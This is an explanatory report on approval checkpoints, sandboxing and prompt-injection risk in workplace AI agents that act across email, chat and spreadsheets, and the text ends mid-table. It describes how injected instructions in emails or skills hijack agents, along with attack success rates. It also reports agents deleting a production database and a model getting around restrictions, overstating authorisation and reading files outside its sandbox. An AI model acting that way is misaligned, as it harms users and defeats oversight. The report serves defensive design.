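# Human Approval and Sandboxed Execution in Workplace AI Agents That Act Across Email, Chat and Spreadsheets

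## What these agents are and how they work across applications

A work agent is an AI system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks across several workplace applications for a user. The user writes a request in ordinary language, such as "move my Thursday meetings and tell everyone why", and the agent reads the calendar, changes the entries and sends the messages. Microsoft, Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral all offer such products in 2026, and Google is testing one with business customers. Because these agents send real emails and change real files, their makers rely on two main safeguards. The agent stops for a person's approval before certain actions, and much of its work runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and credentials the code inside it can reach.

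### The agent loop

Every work agent has a large language model at its centre, a program that takes in text and generates more text. A model on its own can't open a mailbox. The maker therefore wraps it in ordinary software that can, and supplies the model with a list of tools: named functions, each with a short description and the inputs it needs (a "search messages" function might need a sender and a range of dates). To use one, the model outputs a tool call, which is just the name of the function with the inputs filled in. The surrounding software runs the function and adds the result to the text that the model takes in next. Simplified, the whole thing fits in a few lines:

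```
context = maker's instructions + list of tools + user's request
repeat:
    output = model(context)
    if output is a tool call:
        result = run(tool, inputs)
        context = context + output + result
    else:
        show output to the user and stop
```

In this loop, the results of tool calls go into the same context as the user's request, so an email that the agent has opened is in the same text as the instructions it is supposed to follow. The number of rounds is not fixed in advance and may range from one for a single lookup to hundreds for a long job.

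Microsoft's *Application card* for Copilot Cowork, the company's work agent, describes a process with five stages. Cowork receives the instruction. It plans the steps, loading "skills" as needed (specialised capabilities for one kind of work, such as email or scheduling). It carries out each step and shows its progress. Before a sensitive action such as sending or posting, it shows the user a preview to approve. Finally, it returns its answer and any files it has made. The user can send another message partway through, and Cowork will change its plan.

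Mistral's user guide *Safety and approvals* says that Work, the French AI company's agent, doesn't present a plan for approval before it begins. The agent starts immediately, and on longer tasks a to-do list fills in at the side of the screen as it goes. The chat shows each tool call, with the tool's name, inputs, outputs and whether the call succeeded, so the user can follow the steps as they happen but can't read them all beforehand.

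An agent can also run several loops at once. According to Microsoft's *What's new in Copilot Cowork at Ignite 2026* (2026), a feature added for early-access customers in November 2026 splits a complex task among several "subagents", each with its own model. The subagents run side by side, and Cowork then merges their results. Anyone watching has to follow several sequences of steps at once.

### Connectors

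A connector is the link through which an agent reads from or acts in an outside application such as Outlook, Slack or Salesforce. In practice, it is a set of tools and the sign-in they need to work. For example, Mistral says its connector for Linear, a program for tracking software projects, exposes dozens of functions.

Mistral sorts those functions into two groups, a division that is useful for any work agent. Read-only functions get, list or search, and these reads bring information into the agent's context. Interactive functions create, update, delete, send or post, and these writes change something outside the context, usually something that other people will see. Anthropic's *Connect to Microsoft 365*, the help page for a connector that links the company's model Claude to Microsoft's office applications, makes the same distinction. Once someone has connected a company account, Claude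 can always search and analyse the data that the person can see, but it can send email, change the calendar, write files or post messages only if an administrator has enabled the "write tools".

Companies use different names for the links between an agent and other services. Microsoft reserves "connector" for links to services outside Microsoft 365 and sells "plugins" that package connectors with skills, while OpenAI uses "plugin" for the links themselves. The links do the same job under each name, but each connector has its own limits, which can surprise users. For instance, Claude's Microsoft 365 connector can send an email but not one with an attachment, and it can find a OneNote notebook in a search but can't open it.

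### How an agent differs from fixed automation

Companies moved data between applications automatically long before language models. For example, an engineer might write a rule that, when a supplier sends an email with "renewal" in the subject line, copies the number after the word "Total" into cell F12. The engineer sets every step in advance. If the supplier writes "the new annual figure will be" instead of "Total", the rule fails or, worse, copies the wrong number. But it will never reply to the supplier, because the engineer didn't include that step.

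An agent can handle the changed wording because the model picks each step after reading the result of the last one. That freedom also means it can take any action its connectors and permissions allow. *Google Cloud announces 'Gemini agent' as ‘universal agent for work’* (Li, 2026) quotes Google's slogan for its new agent, "give it objectives, not instructions."

A workflow can combine the two approaches. Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI platform for companies, has a design tool in which customers combine a model's judgement with "deterministic nodes and flows", steps that run the same way every time. Gholami (2026), in *Gemini Enterprise for the agentic task force*, says that customers can inspect, test and approve every step of such a workflow before it runs. An open-ended request gives them no such list of steps to test. A company can usefully try the agent on sample tasks to see how often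 it goes wrong, but it can't certify any particular run in advance. The controls therefore have to work during the run or, failing that, leave enough evidence to find and fix mistakes afterwards.

Some agents start on a fixed trigger, which makes them look like fixed automation, but the model still chooses the steps. Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork overview* (2026) explains that Cowork can run a request on a schedule or whenever an email or Teams message comes in.

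### From drafting to acting: Copilot Cowork

The first workplace assistants built on language models mostly answered questions and wrote drafts. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Announces General Availability of Copilot Cowork Following Successful Preview* (2026) contrasts older assistants, which generate summaries, recommendations and draft content, with Cowork, which carries out extended business processes with minimal human intervention.

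When AI assistants only drafted text, a person had to copy the draft, choose the recipient and press "send". These steps were an unplanned check, because the person could catch a mistake such as a wrong price before it did harm, though many people pass drafts on without reading them. An agent does the copying and sending itself, which is most of its appeal but also removes the check. Developers add approval dialogs to restore it.

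Microsoft announced Copilot Cowork on 9 March 2026, presenting it as the step after finding an answer or drafting an email. It said it had worked with Anthropic to integrate the technology behind Claude Cowork, Anthropic's own work agent (Microsoft, *Copilot Cowork*). At first only a limited set of customers could test it. On 30 March Microsoft opened it to companies in Frontier, its early-access programme (Neowin, *Microsoft's Copilot Cowork now generally available with usage-based billing*). It became generally available on 16 June, but it stays off until a company's administrators enable it, and customers pay according to use (Microsoft, *Copilot Cowork is now generally available*, 2026).

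According to Microsoft, as of September 2026 Cowork can draft, send and forward email, sort and delete inbox messages, post in Teams channels and chats, create and decline meetings, build and edit Word, Excel and PowerPoint files, move files between folders, and search across the organisation. Plugins extend it to systems outside Microsoft 365.

In June, Microsoft said that more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, were using Cowork. By 17 November, it put the figure at "nearly 80%". Microsoft doesn't define "using", so a firm where one team has tried Cowork might count the same as one where thousands depend on it. The figures indicate how widely Cowork has spread among large companies, but they are very weak evidence of how much work it does in them. Microsoft (2026) gives a more informative figure for the drug company Lilly, where more than 5,000 people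 use Cowork every month.

On the same day, Microsoft began rolling out Autopilot, which goes a step further, to Frontier customers (Spataro, 2026, *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite*). Unlike Cowork, which carries out tasks that a user has set, Autopilot is always on, has its own account and can act without waiting for a prompt. In one of Microsoft's examples, Autopilot plans, schedules and follows up on a supplier review by itself, including contacting people for updates.

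### Comparable products

ITPro's *Copilot Cowork is now generally available* notes that Anthropic launched Claude Cowork in January 2026, two months before Microsoft announced its version. Through the Microsoft 365 connector, Claude can now do most of what Microsoft's own agent does in Outlook, OneDrive, SharePoint and Teams if the administrator has enabled the write tools. Claude has been able to post in Teams only since September 2026. Anthropic adds a header to each email Claude sends, identifying it as agent-initiated. Teams messages, file changes and calendar entries are not tagged this way for now, so a colleague reading a Teams channel may not be able to tell whether Claude or a person wrote a post.

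OpenAI released ChatGPT Work on 9 July 2026. It connects to Slack, Teams, Google Drive, SharePoint, email, calendars and customer databases, and it can work on a project for hours, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026). The desktop version can also operate the user's own computer, clicking and typing in local applications, so some of the work happens outside any cloud environment. OpenAI had already introduced shared agents for teams in April. These run in the cloud, and colleagues can use them together in ChatGPT or Slack, according to OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026).

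Google announced what it calls a universal Gemini agent on 8 October 2026. Kurian (2026) says in *Gemini at Work 2026* that it works directly inside Gmail, Drive, Docs, Sheets, Chat and Calendar. StartupCafe's *Google Cloud lansează un agent Gemini AI pentru muncă* (2026) lists outside systems it can connect to, including Microsoft Office, Teams, Slack, Salesforce and Jira. When it was announced, the agent was open only to enterprise customers in a private preview. Sood (2026) cautions in *Google just gave Gemini a new role to fill at work* that its reliability on complicated tasks remains to be seen. In September, Daley (2026) had announced a more modest capability in *Less switching, more flow*, which let users prompt Gemini from within Gmail, Drive, Docs, Slides or Chat to complete tasks across those applications.

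Mistral's Work sends email through Gmail or Outlook, posts in Slack, creates calendar events and edits Notion pages and SharePoint files. By default, it asks for approval before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything, though a user can turn off these requests for a given function.

Nearly all of this information comes from the products' makers. It is good evidence of what the products can do, but weaker evidence of how well they do it.

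### An example: the supplier renewal

Suppose that an employee in a purchasing department gives a work agent this request: read our packaging supplier's recent emails, update the renewal price in the shared contracts spreadsheet, post a summary in the team's chat channel and send the supplier a reply. The old price was 48,000 euros a year and the new one is 51,600. (The company and the figures are invented.) A typical run has four reads and then three writes:

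| Step | Kind | Where | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read | Mailbox | Searches for recent messages from the supplier |
| 2 | Read | Mailbox | Opens the latest three and finds the new price |
| 3 | Read | Shared drive | Searches for the contracts spreadsheet |
| 4 | Read | Spreadsheet | Opens it and finds the supplier's row and the old price |
| 5 | Write | Spreadsheet | Replaces 48,000 with 51,600 |
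| 6 | Write | Team chat | Posts a summary of the change in the channel |
| 7 | Write | Email | Sends a reply to the supplier |

According to their makers' documentation, Copilot Cowork, Claude and Mistral's Work can each do all seven steps today. The steps can vary between runs of the same request. An agent might open the spreadsheet first, or read eight emails because the first three mention two different prices. A well-behaved agent would stop at that point and ask which price is right. Microsoft and Mistral both say their agents ask for clarification.

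The three writes differ in how far they reach and how easily someone can undo them. A colleague can quickly restore a spreadsheet cell's old value, if anyone notices the change. The employee can delete a chat post, but the team may already have read it. The email leaves the company, and no one can reliably recall it. Mistral warns users that the stop button may come too late and that an action that has reached the outside system counts as done. By step 7 the context also holds the contents of the spreadsheet, quite possibly including what the company pays other suppliers, and the model can draw on all of it when writing to an outsider.

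Ordinary mistakes are possible at every step. When Microsoft evaluated Cowork, it counted wrong recipients, unsupported claims and unfinished tasks among the bad outcomes. Here those would be a reply to the wrong contact, a price that appears in none of the emails, or a spreadsheet change that the team never heard about. The wording of the request matters too. One of Anthropic's sample requests is "Draft a reply to the latest email from the vendor, but don't send it." Without the last four words, it is ambiguous whether the agent should send the reply.

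Four controls apply to these steps at the line of the loop where the software runs a tool call. Approval holds back a write, such as the email in step 7, until the employee allows, changes or refuses it. Isolation confines the code that the agent runs, such as a script that edits the spreadsheet, to a sandbox with limited access to files, networks and credentials. Permissions determine which mailboxes, files and channels the tool calls can reach, and most of these products use the employee's own permissions. Records, chiefly the audit log, show who or what did which action, on which data, and when, so that the company can reconstruct the run if the supplier questions an email.

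## The security gaps that open when an agent reads and acts in many applications

A work agent that reads an inbox and writes to a spreadsheet can cause harm in three ways. In indirect prompt injection, someone outside the company plants instructions in a message, and the agent may follow them as if they came from its user. The agent can also misread a request or pick the wrong recipient without any attacker involved. Finally, a program that the agent writes and runs can delete, overwrite or expose things that nobody meant it to touch.

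These gaps overlap but need different controls. Harmful code may come from an injected instruction or an ordinary bug, and a misdirected email looks the same in the sent folder whether an attack or a model error caused it. A filter that looks for hidden instructions can't catch bugs or model errors. A sandbox can limit what a bad script reaches, but it won't stop the agent from emailing the wrong person through a connector.

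### Where each gap enters the supplier renewal

In the supplier-renewal example, injection can enter at step 2, when the agent opens the supplier's messages. Even if the supplier is honest, an attacker may have taken over its mailbox or sent a separate message that turns up in the same search. Malicious text in a shared file could have the same effect at step 4. The damage appears only in the writes that follow: a false price in the spreadsheet, a misleading post, or a reply that reveals what the company pays other suppliers.

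Attackers can also get in through add-ons. Microsoft doesn't validate the custom skills that users write for Copilot Cowork, and outside publishers supply many of its plugins. A skill consists of instructions by design, so an attacker who wrote one wouldn't need to hide the malicious instructions.

Mistakes can enter at any step, starting with the request. Microsoft warns that Cowork might misinterpret ambiguous or overly broad instructions. "Update the renewal price" could mean replacing the old figure or adding a new one beside it, and an agent that wrongly replaces the figure erases the price history. At step 7, the agent might reply to everyone on the thread when the employee meant only the account manager.

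At step 5, the agent might edit the spreadsheet with a script. A script that replaces every 48,000 in the workbook with 51,600 would correct the packaging supplier's row but wrongly change any other contract that cost the same. The employee, who checks only the supplier's row, would see the right number.

### Damage without an attacker

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent, which builds software from plain-language requests, deleted a production database (the live data that a running service depends on). *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) attributes the deletion to an overly broad sandbox configuration, which gave the agent write access to live systems during a development task. The case is only a partial guide to office work, but an office agent can easily have too much access as well, such as edit rights to a whole shared drive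 when its task is to change one cell. The damage from a mistake depends on what the agent can reach as well as on the mistake itself.

Some agent behaviour falls between a mistake and an attack. Anthropic monitored its staff's use of its model Claude Fable 5.1 and found that in less than 0.01% of monitored outputs, the model got around a restriction to achieve some version of the user's goal. Sometimes it overstated what the user had authorised. An outside tester also caught the model reading files outside its sandbox. Anthropic reports both findings in the model's system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities and safety tests.

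### Why models follow instructions in emails

Prompt injection is possible because the model reads an opened email in the same context as the instructions from the agent's maker and the user's request. Markers show where each part begins, and developers train models to give priority to the maker and the user. But this priority is a learned tendency, and nothing outside the model enforces it.

The programmer Simon Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that he coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. Current language models have no separate input for data.

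Having the agent ignore every instruction in an email wouldn't work. A supplier might write "please confirm the new price by Friday", and the employee may want the agent to do that. Legitimate and hostile requests can have the same wording. The difference is whether the employee would agree to them, which the agent often can't tell from the text alone.

Ordinary access checks are also a poor defence against injected instructions, because an agent that follows one makes its tool call with a real user's valid sign-in. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies, notes more generally that a valid credential may allow access without establishing which actions someone has authorised.

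### The combination argument

An injected instruction can do little if the agent has nothing worth stealing or no way to send it anywhere. Willison's argument identifies the combination that makes theft possible:

1. The agent can read private data.
2. The agent takes in content that an attacker can write.
3. The agent can send information somewhere that the attacker can read it.
4. The model sometimes follows instructions in the content it takes in, and nothing reliably stops it.

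If all four are true, an attacker can write a message that at least sometimes causes the agent to collect private data and send it out. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the first three. He treats the fourth as a fact about language models in general, but it belongs on the list because training and filters are attempts to make it false. Removing one of the agent's abilities prevents the attack by making one of the first three false.

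Work agents easily meet these conditions. A mailbox meets the first two by itself, since it holds private messages and anyone can send mail to it. Email is also the obvious way to meet the third, sending data out, but Willison points out that loading an image from the web or showing the user a link to click can also carry data to an attacker. Companies often give their agents far more access than a task needs, which puts more private data within the agent's reach.

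Willison wrote that an attacker can "easily" trick an agent with all three abilities. That was fair in June 2025, when he could list more than a dozen products in which researchers had found this kind of flaw, including Microsoft 365 Copilot, Slack and ChatGPT. The vendors mostly fixed the flaws by blocking the route through which data could leave, so the model remained just as likely to follow an attacker's instructions. "Easily" is probably too strong for the best models of late 2026, but the argument holds as long as attacks sometimes work.

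The trifecta covers only data leaks. An injected instruction can also do damage by changing a price or deleting a calendar entry, even if the agent has no way to send data out of the company.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the argument into a rule for developers, and widens it to cover damage as well as leaks. Until someone finds a way to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

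- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not run autonomously. It needs supervision, through a person's approval or some other reliable check.

Meta gives the example of an agent that manages an inbox. The developer could remove A by limiting the agent to messages from trusted senders, remove B by running it in a test environment without real data, or restrict C by letting it send email only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

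Neither of the first two options works well for the supplier renewal. The supplier is a trusted sender, but that doesn't help if someone else controls its mailbox. Without private data, the agent has no contracts spreadsheet to update. That leaves C, so the agent needs human approval.

The same thing happens with most useful office tasks, which is the main objection to the rule. Few companies would pay for an agent that can't read outside email, can't open company files or can't change anything. So in an office the Rule of Two mostly means asking a person before the agent writes. Meta partly concedes this, saying it expects the rule to fit some sought-after uses badly, such as background processes, where a human check is disruptive or ineffective. It also admits that a design that follows the rule can fail when a user blindly confirms a warning.

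I think the rule remains useful for sorting tasks, though.

An agent that summarises the inbox every morning but can't send anything has only A and B, so it can run without supervision. Meta also allows an agent to change its properties during a session. For example, it could search the web without access to private data, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Meta lists honest mistakes among the threats that the rule doesn't address.

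### How often attacks succeed

The most widely used test comes from Gray Swan, a security company that runs public competitions in which people try to hijack AI agents. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe one such competition, with co-authors from OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and the British and American government institutes that test AI. Gray Swan selected 1,804 of the submitted attacks, favouring those that worked on several models, and grouped them into 37 scenarios. The attacks are designed to make an agent do something irreversible, such as leak private data, destroy files or make a payment.

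According to Anthropic's system card, a single attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. Among other companies' models, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash did best, with attackers succeeding 9.2% of the time given 15 attempts. For most of the others, the rate was between 24% and 53%. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because Gray Swan tested the other companies' models through their public services, which may include extra safeguards.

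Anthropic also reports harder tests, some of which use Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns from its failures. The added safeguards are mainly "probes", which check the results of tool calls for injected instructions before the model acts on them. In the browser test, the safeguards also include a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls.

| Test of Fable 5.1 | Scenarios | Attempts per scenario | Success per attempt, no added safeguards | With safeguards |
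|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's fixed attacks | 37 | 1 | 0.1% | Not reported |
| Shade, coding | 40 | 200 | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| Stronger Shade, coding | 40 | 200 | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Shade, operating a screen | 14 | 200 | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Browser use in Claude Cowork | 110 | 10 | 2.64% | 0% |

In the fixed-attack test, no attack succeeded when the model acted through tools, as an agent does with connectors, even with 15 attempts. When the model operated a screen by clicking and typing, 4.1% of attacks succeeded. This suggests that an agent is safer using an email connector than clicking through a mail program, at least against known attacks.

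The 56.87% comes from the stronger attacker, which Gray Swan trained on the same 40 scenarios that it then used for the test, an advantage that real attackers rarely have. When a safety classifier blocks a request to Fable 5.1 because it seems to involve hacking, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Every successful attack in this test went through Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered directly led to one. A product is therefore only as resistant as the weakest model that may answer. Microsoft's application card names the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 as models behind Copilot Cowork, although that list may lag behind the product. Microsoft says it tested whether attackers could manipulate Cowork into sending emails to unintended recipients or skipping approval, but its description of the tests gives no success rates.

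OpenAI's results show that instructions in content are much harder to resist than instructions from a user. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that about 0.05% of direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded, against 3.77% of indirect ones. TechRepublic rightly cautions that these are success rates in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a real breach.

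Newer models have appeared since. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that it did as well as or better than Opus 5 on every injection test, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) introduced the successor to Fable 5.1 on 9 November. Gray Swan now also publishes a comparison that it says it funds itself. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best in that comparison, with a 2.3% chance of compromise across 15 attacks, and that Claude models were close behind. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 94.3%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a figure of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Because the range is so wide, a company's choice of model may matter more than any setting it changes afterwards.

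### Why a low rate is not a guarantee

Attackers can try more than once. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 0.1% and k at 15, that is about 1.5%. The measured figure for Fable 5.1 was lower, at 1.0%, probably because attacks nearly always fail in some scenarios and succeed repeatedly in others. Repeated attempts helped attackers far more against an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. VentureBeat reports that attacks on it through a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt figure only to 57.1%.

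An attacker can also send the same email to a thousand inboxes, as Anthropic notes. At a success rate of 0.1%, the attacker would expect about one success.

Test scores also depend on which attacks are in the test. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Opus 5's original result on the Gray Swan benchmark, a 2.0% chance of compromise within 15 attempts. After Gray Swan updated the benchmark, which let Anthropic add nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its report, the figure for the same model was 4.8%. Part of the difference may come from other changes to the test.

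Training has the same limitation. OpenAI built an automated attacker, GPT-Red, to find attacks that it could then train its models to resist. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models had already saturated the commonly used robustness tests, so those tests could no longer reveal much. Training against a stronger attacker makes a model resist the attacks it finds and similar ones, but can't show that no other wording would work, because there is no complete list of wordings to check.

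The safeguards in Claude Cowork stopped every attack in 110 browser scenarios, but a test of that size can miss real vulnerabilities. If the scenarios were a random sample of real situations, and 2.7% of real situations were vulnerable, the test would still find no successful attack about one time in twenty. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* also reported no successful attacks across 129 scenarios for Opus 5, and noted that OpenAI had admitted the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

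Filters are often language models too, and Wang and colleagues point out that an attacker who can manipulate the agent's model may also be able to manipulate the filter. Two layers are still better than one, particularly when one inspects inputs and the other outputs, because an attack has to defeat both. But Willison's comparison with web security, where stopping 95% of attacks is a failing grade, still applies, because attackers look for the cases that get through.

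### Designs that separate instructions from data

A guarantee requires a system in which untrusted text can't choose the agent's actions, however persuasive it is to a model. CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, is the best-known attempt. For the supplier renewal, it would work roughly like this:

1. One model sees the employee's request but none of the emails. It writes a short program: find the supplier's latest messages, extract the new price, put it in the contracts spreadsheet, post a summary and reply to the supplier.
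2. A second model reads the emails and returns the price. It has no tools, so an injected instruction can't make it send or change anything.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps track of where each piece of data came from. Before each tool call it checks a set of rules, such as "data from the contracts spreadsheet may not go to an outside address".

An email can no longer add a step to the task, because the program was complete before any email entered the system. CaMeL protects the choice of actions and the movement of data, but it does not ensure that the data is true, so an email can still supply a false price. It also does not correct the first model if that model misinterpreted the employee's request.

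The guarantee requires giving up some of the flexibility that makes agents useful. A request such as "read the supplier's emails and deal with whatever they ask for" is hard to turn into a program in advance, because the emails determine the steps. Someone also has to write rules that are strict enough to prevent the leak without blocking legitimate work or repeatedly questioning the user. Willison, who had called CaMeL a promising direction, warns that such designs help developers who build an application from scratch but not users who combine tools themselves. Users do this when they connect another plugin to a work agent.

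Product makers have been slow to adopt these ideas. Wang and colleagues examined 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found that 15 asked a person to approve actions while the agent ran. None used trust labelling, in which the system marks data by how far it can be trusted, much as CaMeL tracks where data came from. None used "intent anchoring", which checks each action against the user's original request. The researchers had found eight papers on trust labelling and five on intent anchoring. They conclude that human participation is the more reliable foundation for now, though product makers could equally be avoiding the newer designs because they are expensive to build and awkward to use.

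## Approval checkpoints: what the agent must ask before doing

An approval checkpoint is a point where an agent stops until a person allows, changes or refuses its next action. In the supplier renewal, the agent would write its reply to the supplier and show it to the employee before sending it. Microsoft calls these approvals Copilot Cowork's "primary safety mechanism". They can fail because the employee clicks "Send" without reading, or earlier, because the agent didn't stop at the right action or didn't show what mattered about it.

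### The parts of a checkpoint

A checkpoint starts with a trigger, the condition that makes the agent stop. The trigger may be a type of action (sending any email), a detail of the action (sending an email to an outside address) or an estimate of the action's risk.

The person approving an action needs to see what it will do. According to Microsoft, Cowork previews the content of some actions, such as an email, a Teams message or a meeting, and summarizes others. It marks medium-risk and high-risk actions with their risk level. The user can also select "Show parameters" to see the technical details. This option matters most when Cowork shows only a summary, because a summary can leave out an incorrect input.

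Cowork's dialog offers a button named after the action ("Send", "Post" or "Create"), a "Don't ask again" option and "Cancel". When several requests are waiting, "Approve All" approves them all at once. None of these options lets the employee edit the action, so someone who likes a reply except for its last sentence would have to cancel it and tell Cowork what to write instead. By contrast, Wang and colleagues note that LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents, offers "edit" alongside "approve" and "reject".

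The answers also differ in which actions they cover. "Send" covers one email. "Don't ask again" is a standing approval for similar actions during the rest of the conversation. Microsoft doesn't define "similar", so it's unclear whether an employee who selects this option for the supplier's reply has also approved an email to someone else. Mistral is more precise about its agent, Work, where "Always allow" covers one function for the session. That approval is still broad if the function sends email, because it can send any text to any address.

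Finally, if nobody answers an approval request, the safe rule is not to take the action. Cowork gives a task the status "Needs user input" while it waits, and Microsoft's guide mentions no time limit. Waiting can also do harm, for example if the supplier's offer expires on Friday and the reply is still pending on Monday.

### Controls that look similar

An agent asks a clarifying question to get missing information, such as which of two prices is right. The model usually decides whether to ask, and the question need not come before a risky action. If a user selects "Skip" on one of Cowork's questions, Cowork carries on with the information it has, so it may have to guess. But if the user selects "Cancel" on an approval, Cowork leaves out that action and carries on with the rest of the task. Answering a question doesn't count as approval, so an employee who confirms that 51,600 euros is the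 right price hasn't approved any particular email.

A notification reports an action but, unlike an approval request, does not hold it back. The two are easy to confuse because products often deliver approval requests as notifications. For example, *Google expands Gemini Enterprise with governance features* (Mitchell, 2026) describes an inbox that groups agents' messages into errors, completed work and items that need the user's input. A message about completed work can help someone find a mistake, but it comes too late to prevent it.

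An agent can also save its reply as a draft in the mailbox, which the employee sends later or not at all. This is a stronger control than an approval because the agent doesn't need a sending function, and the employee can edit the text. But the employee has to send the email themselves, and the agent can't do any later step that depends on the email being sent.

Approval matters most for actions that can't be undone. An undo button may be enough for a spreadsheet cell, but it's no use for an email that the supplier has already read. Microsoft claims that its approval system "ensures no irreversible action is taken without explicit human consent". That is true only if the approval triggers cover every irreversible action, and it's hard to list them all.

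The agent hands a few steps to the user instead of asking permission to do them. Mynavi News' *Microsoft EdgeにAIエージェントの新機能、複数サイトにまたがる作業を自動化* (2026) reports that when Cowork reaches a sign-in or payment in Microsoft's Edge browser, the user takes over. For other sensitive actions there, Cowork asks the user for confirmation.

### Approving a plan, an action or a finished result

Approving a plan takes the least effort, since one decision covers the whole task. Wang and colleagues describe ACE, a research design in which the user approves an abstract plan instead of each step. For the renewal, the plan might be "find the new price, update the contracts spreadsheet, tell the team, reply to the supplier". An employee who didn't want the team to know yet could remove that step. But nobody could spot a wrong price or recipient at that stage, because the agent hasn't opened the emails.

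An approved plan also offers little protection if the agent can depart from it. Most work agents choose their steps as they go, so an injected instruction in the supplier's email could add an action that the employee never saw. To prevent this, the software would have to refuse any tool call that isn't in the plan, much as CaMeL does.

When people approve single actions, they see the real recipient, text and numbers, but only for one action at a time. Suppose the agent puts 51,600 in the spreadsheet and, a few minutes later, 56,100 in the reply to the supplier. Each request looks reasonable by itself, so the employee has to remember the first number to notice the error in the second. This approach also produces the most approval requests.

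An employee can approve a finished result if the agent can do the work somewhere it has no effect yet. Programmers work this way with pull requests, which are proposed changes that a colleague reviews before they become part of the main code. Devin, a coding agent, asks for approval of its plan and later of its pull request. An office agent could similarly edit a copy of the spreadsheet and ask the employee to accept all the changes together. For email, the only equivalent is the draft.

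The best checkpoint depends on how much of the task the user has already specified. The renewal request lists its own steps, so approving a plan would add little, and the employee does better to check the finished spreadsheet and the text of the email. With a vague request such as "sort out the packaging contract", the agent chooses the steps, so reviewing its plan would let the employee catch a misunderstanding before it does any damage.

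Google's approach combines two of these approvals. When a company approves a workflow before deploying it, that approval covers the plan for every later run. Teams can also add checkpoints where staff approve actions or give guidance while the workflow runs, according to Mitchell.

### How a run stops and starts again

The simplest way to wait for an answer would be to keep the program running until the person clicks. But that person may be on holiday, and if the server restarted, the run would be lost. So the software saves the run and stops it. In the agent loop, the part that handles a tool call changes like this:

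```
if output is a tool call:
    if this call needs approval:
        save the tool, its inputs and the run so far
        ask the person, then stop
    else:
        run the tool and continue

when the answer arrives:
    if approved: result = run(saved tool, saved inputs)
    if refused:  result = "the user refused this action"
    add the result to the saved context and continue
```

The approval check runs in ordinary software, outside the model. A developer could instead put "always ask before sending email" in the model's instructions, but that would work only if the model followed the rule every time, even when an injected instruction told it not to. Wang and colleagues sharply criticize safety rules of this kind, comparing them to a promise by the agent to behave.

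Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide for developers who build agents on the company's cloud services, shows a more elaborate version. In a design called Code Mode, the model writes a short program that calls several tools. The developer marks any function that needs permission with the setting `requiresApproval: true`. If the supplier renewal ran this way, with approval required only for email, it would go as follows:

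1. The program reads the supplier's emails, changes the spreadsheet cell and posts in the team's chat. The software logs each completed call with its result.
2. The program calls the function that sends email. Before the function runs, the software records its name and inputs, including the recipient and the text, and pauses the program.
3. The employee opens the pending request, perhaps hours later, and approves it.
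4. The software runs the same program again. For each call that it has already completed, it takes the result from the log instead of repeating the action, so the team doesn't get a second post.
5. The program reaches the email again. This time the software sends it, and the program continues.

The software keeps the program and the recorded inputs, so the employee approves the same email that will go out. If the model rewrote the email after approval, the text might differ from the preview.

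But the log also preserves old information. If the supplier sends a corrected price while the request is waiting, the second pass still takes the old price from the log, and the agent sends an outdated reply. The developer could have the agent check for new messages after a long wait, but if that changed the email, the employee would have to approve it again.

A refusal is hard to handle because later steps may depend on the refused one. Mistral says that Work either skips the step or asks how to proceed, while Cowork skips it and moves on. If the employee refuses the spreadsheet change, the agent shouldn't tell the team that it has updated the price. The model might also try to achieve the same goal another way, such as by posting the text of a refused email in a shared channel. A checkpoint would catch this only if posting triggers one too.

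Cloudflare lets developers decide what happens when nobody answers an approval request. In its expense claim example, the software waits up to seven days and then reports an error instead of paying. In another example, it sends a reminder after four hours and passes the request to a manager after 24. Cloudflare says such a wait can last for months without keeping the agent running.

The guide also shows how to require several approvers. The software counts the approvals, rejects a second one from the same person and carries out the action once enough people have agreed. Cowork and Work instead ask the person who set the task. That person knows best what the request meant, but is also the most likely to miss a mistake in it. This kind of checkpoint wouldn't be enough for a company that wants two people to approve a payment.

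Cloudflare's sample record of decisions has columns for who decided, when and why, but not for the content of the action. A company that later needs to show exactly which text an employee approved would have to store that text separately.

### How the products compare

| Product | What triggers a request | What the person sees | Possible answers | Reach of a standing approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
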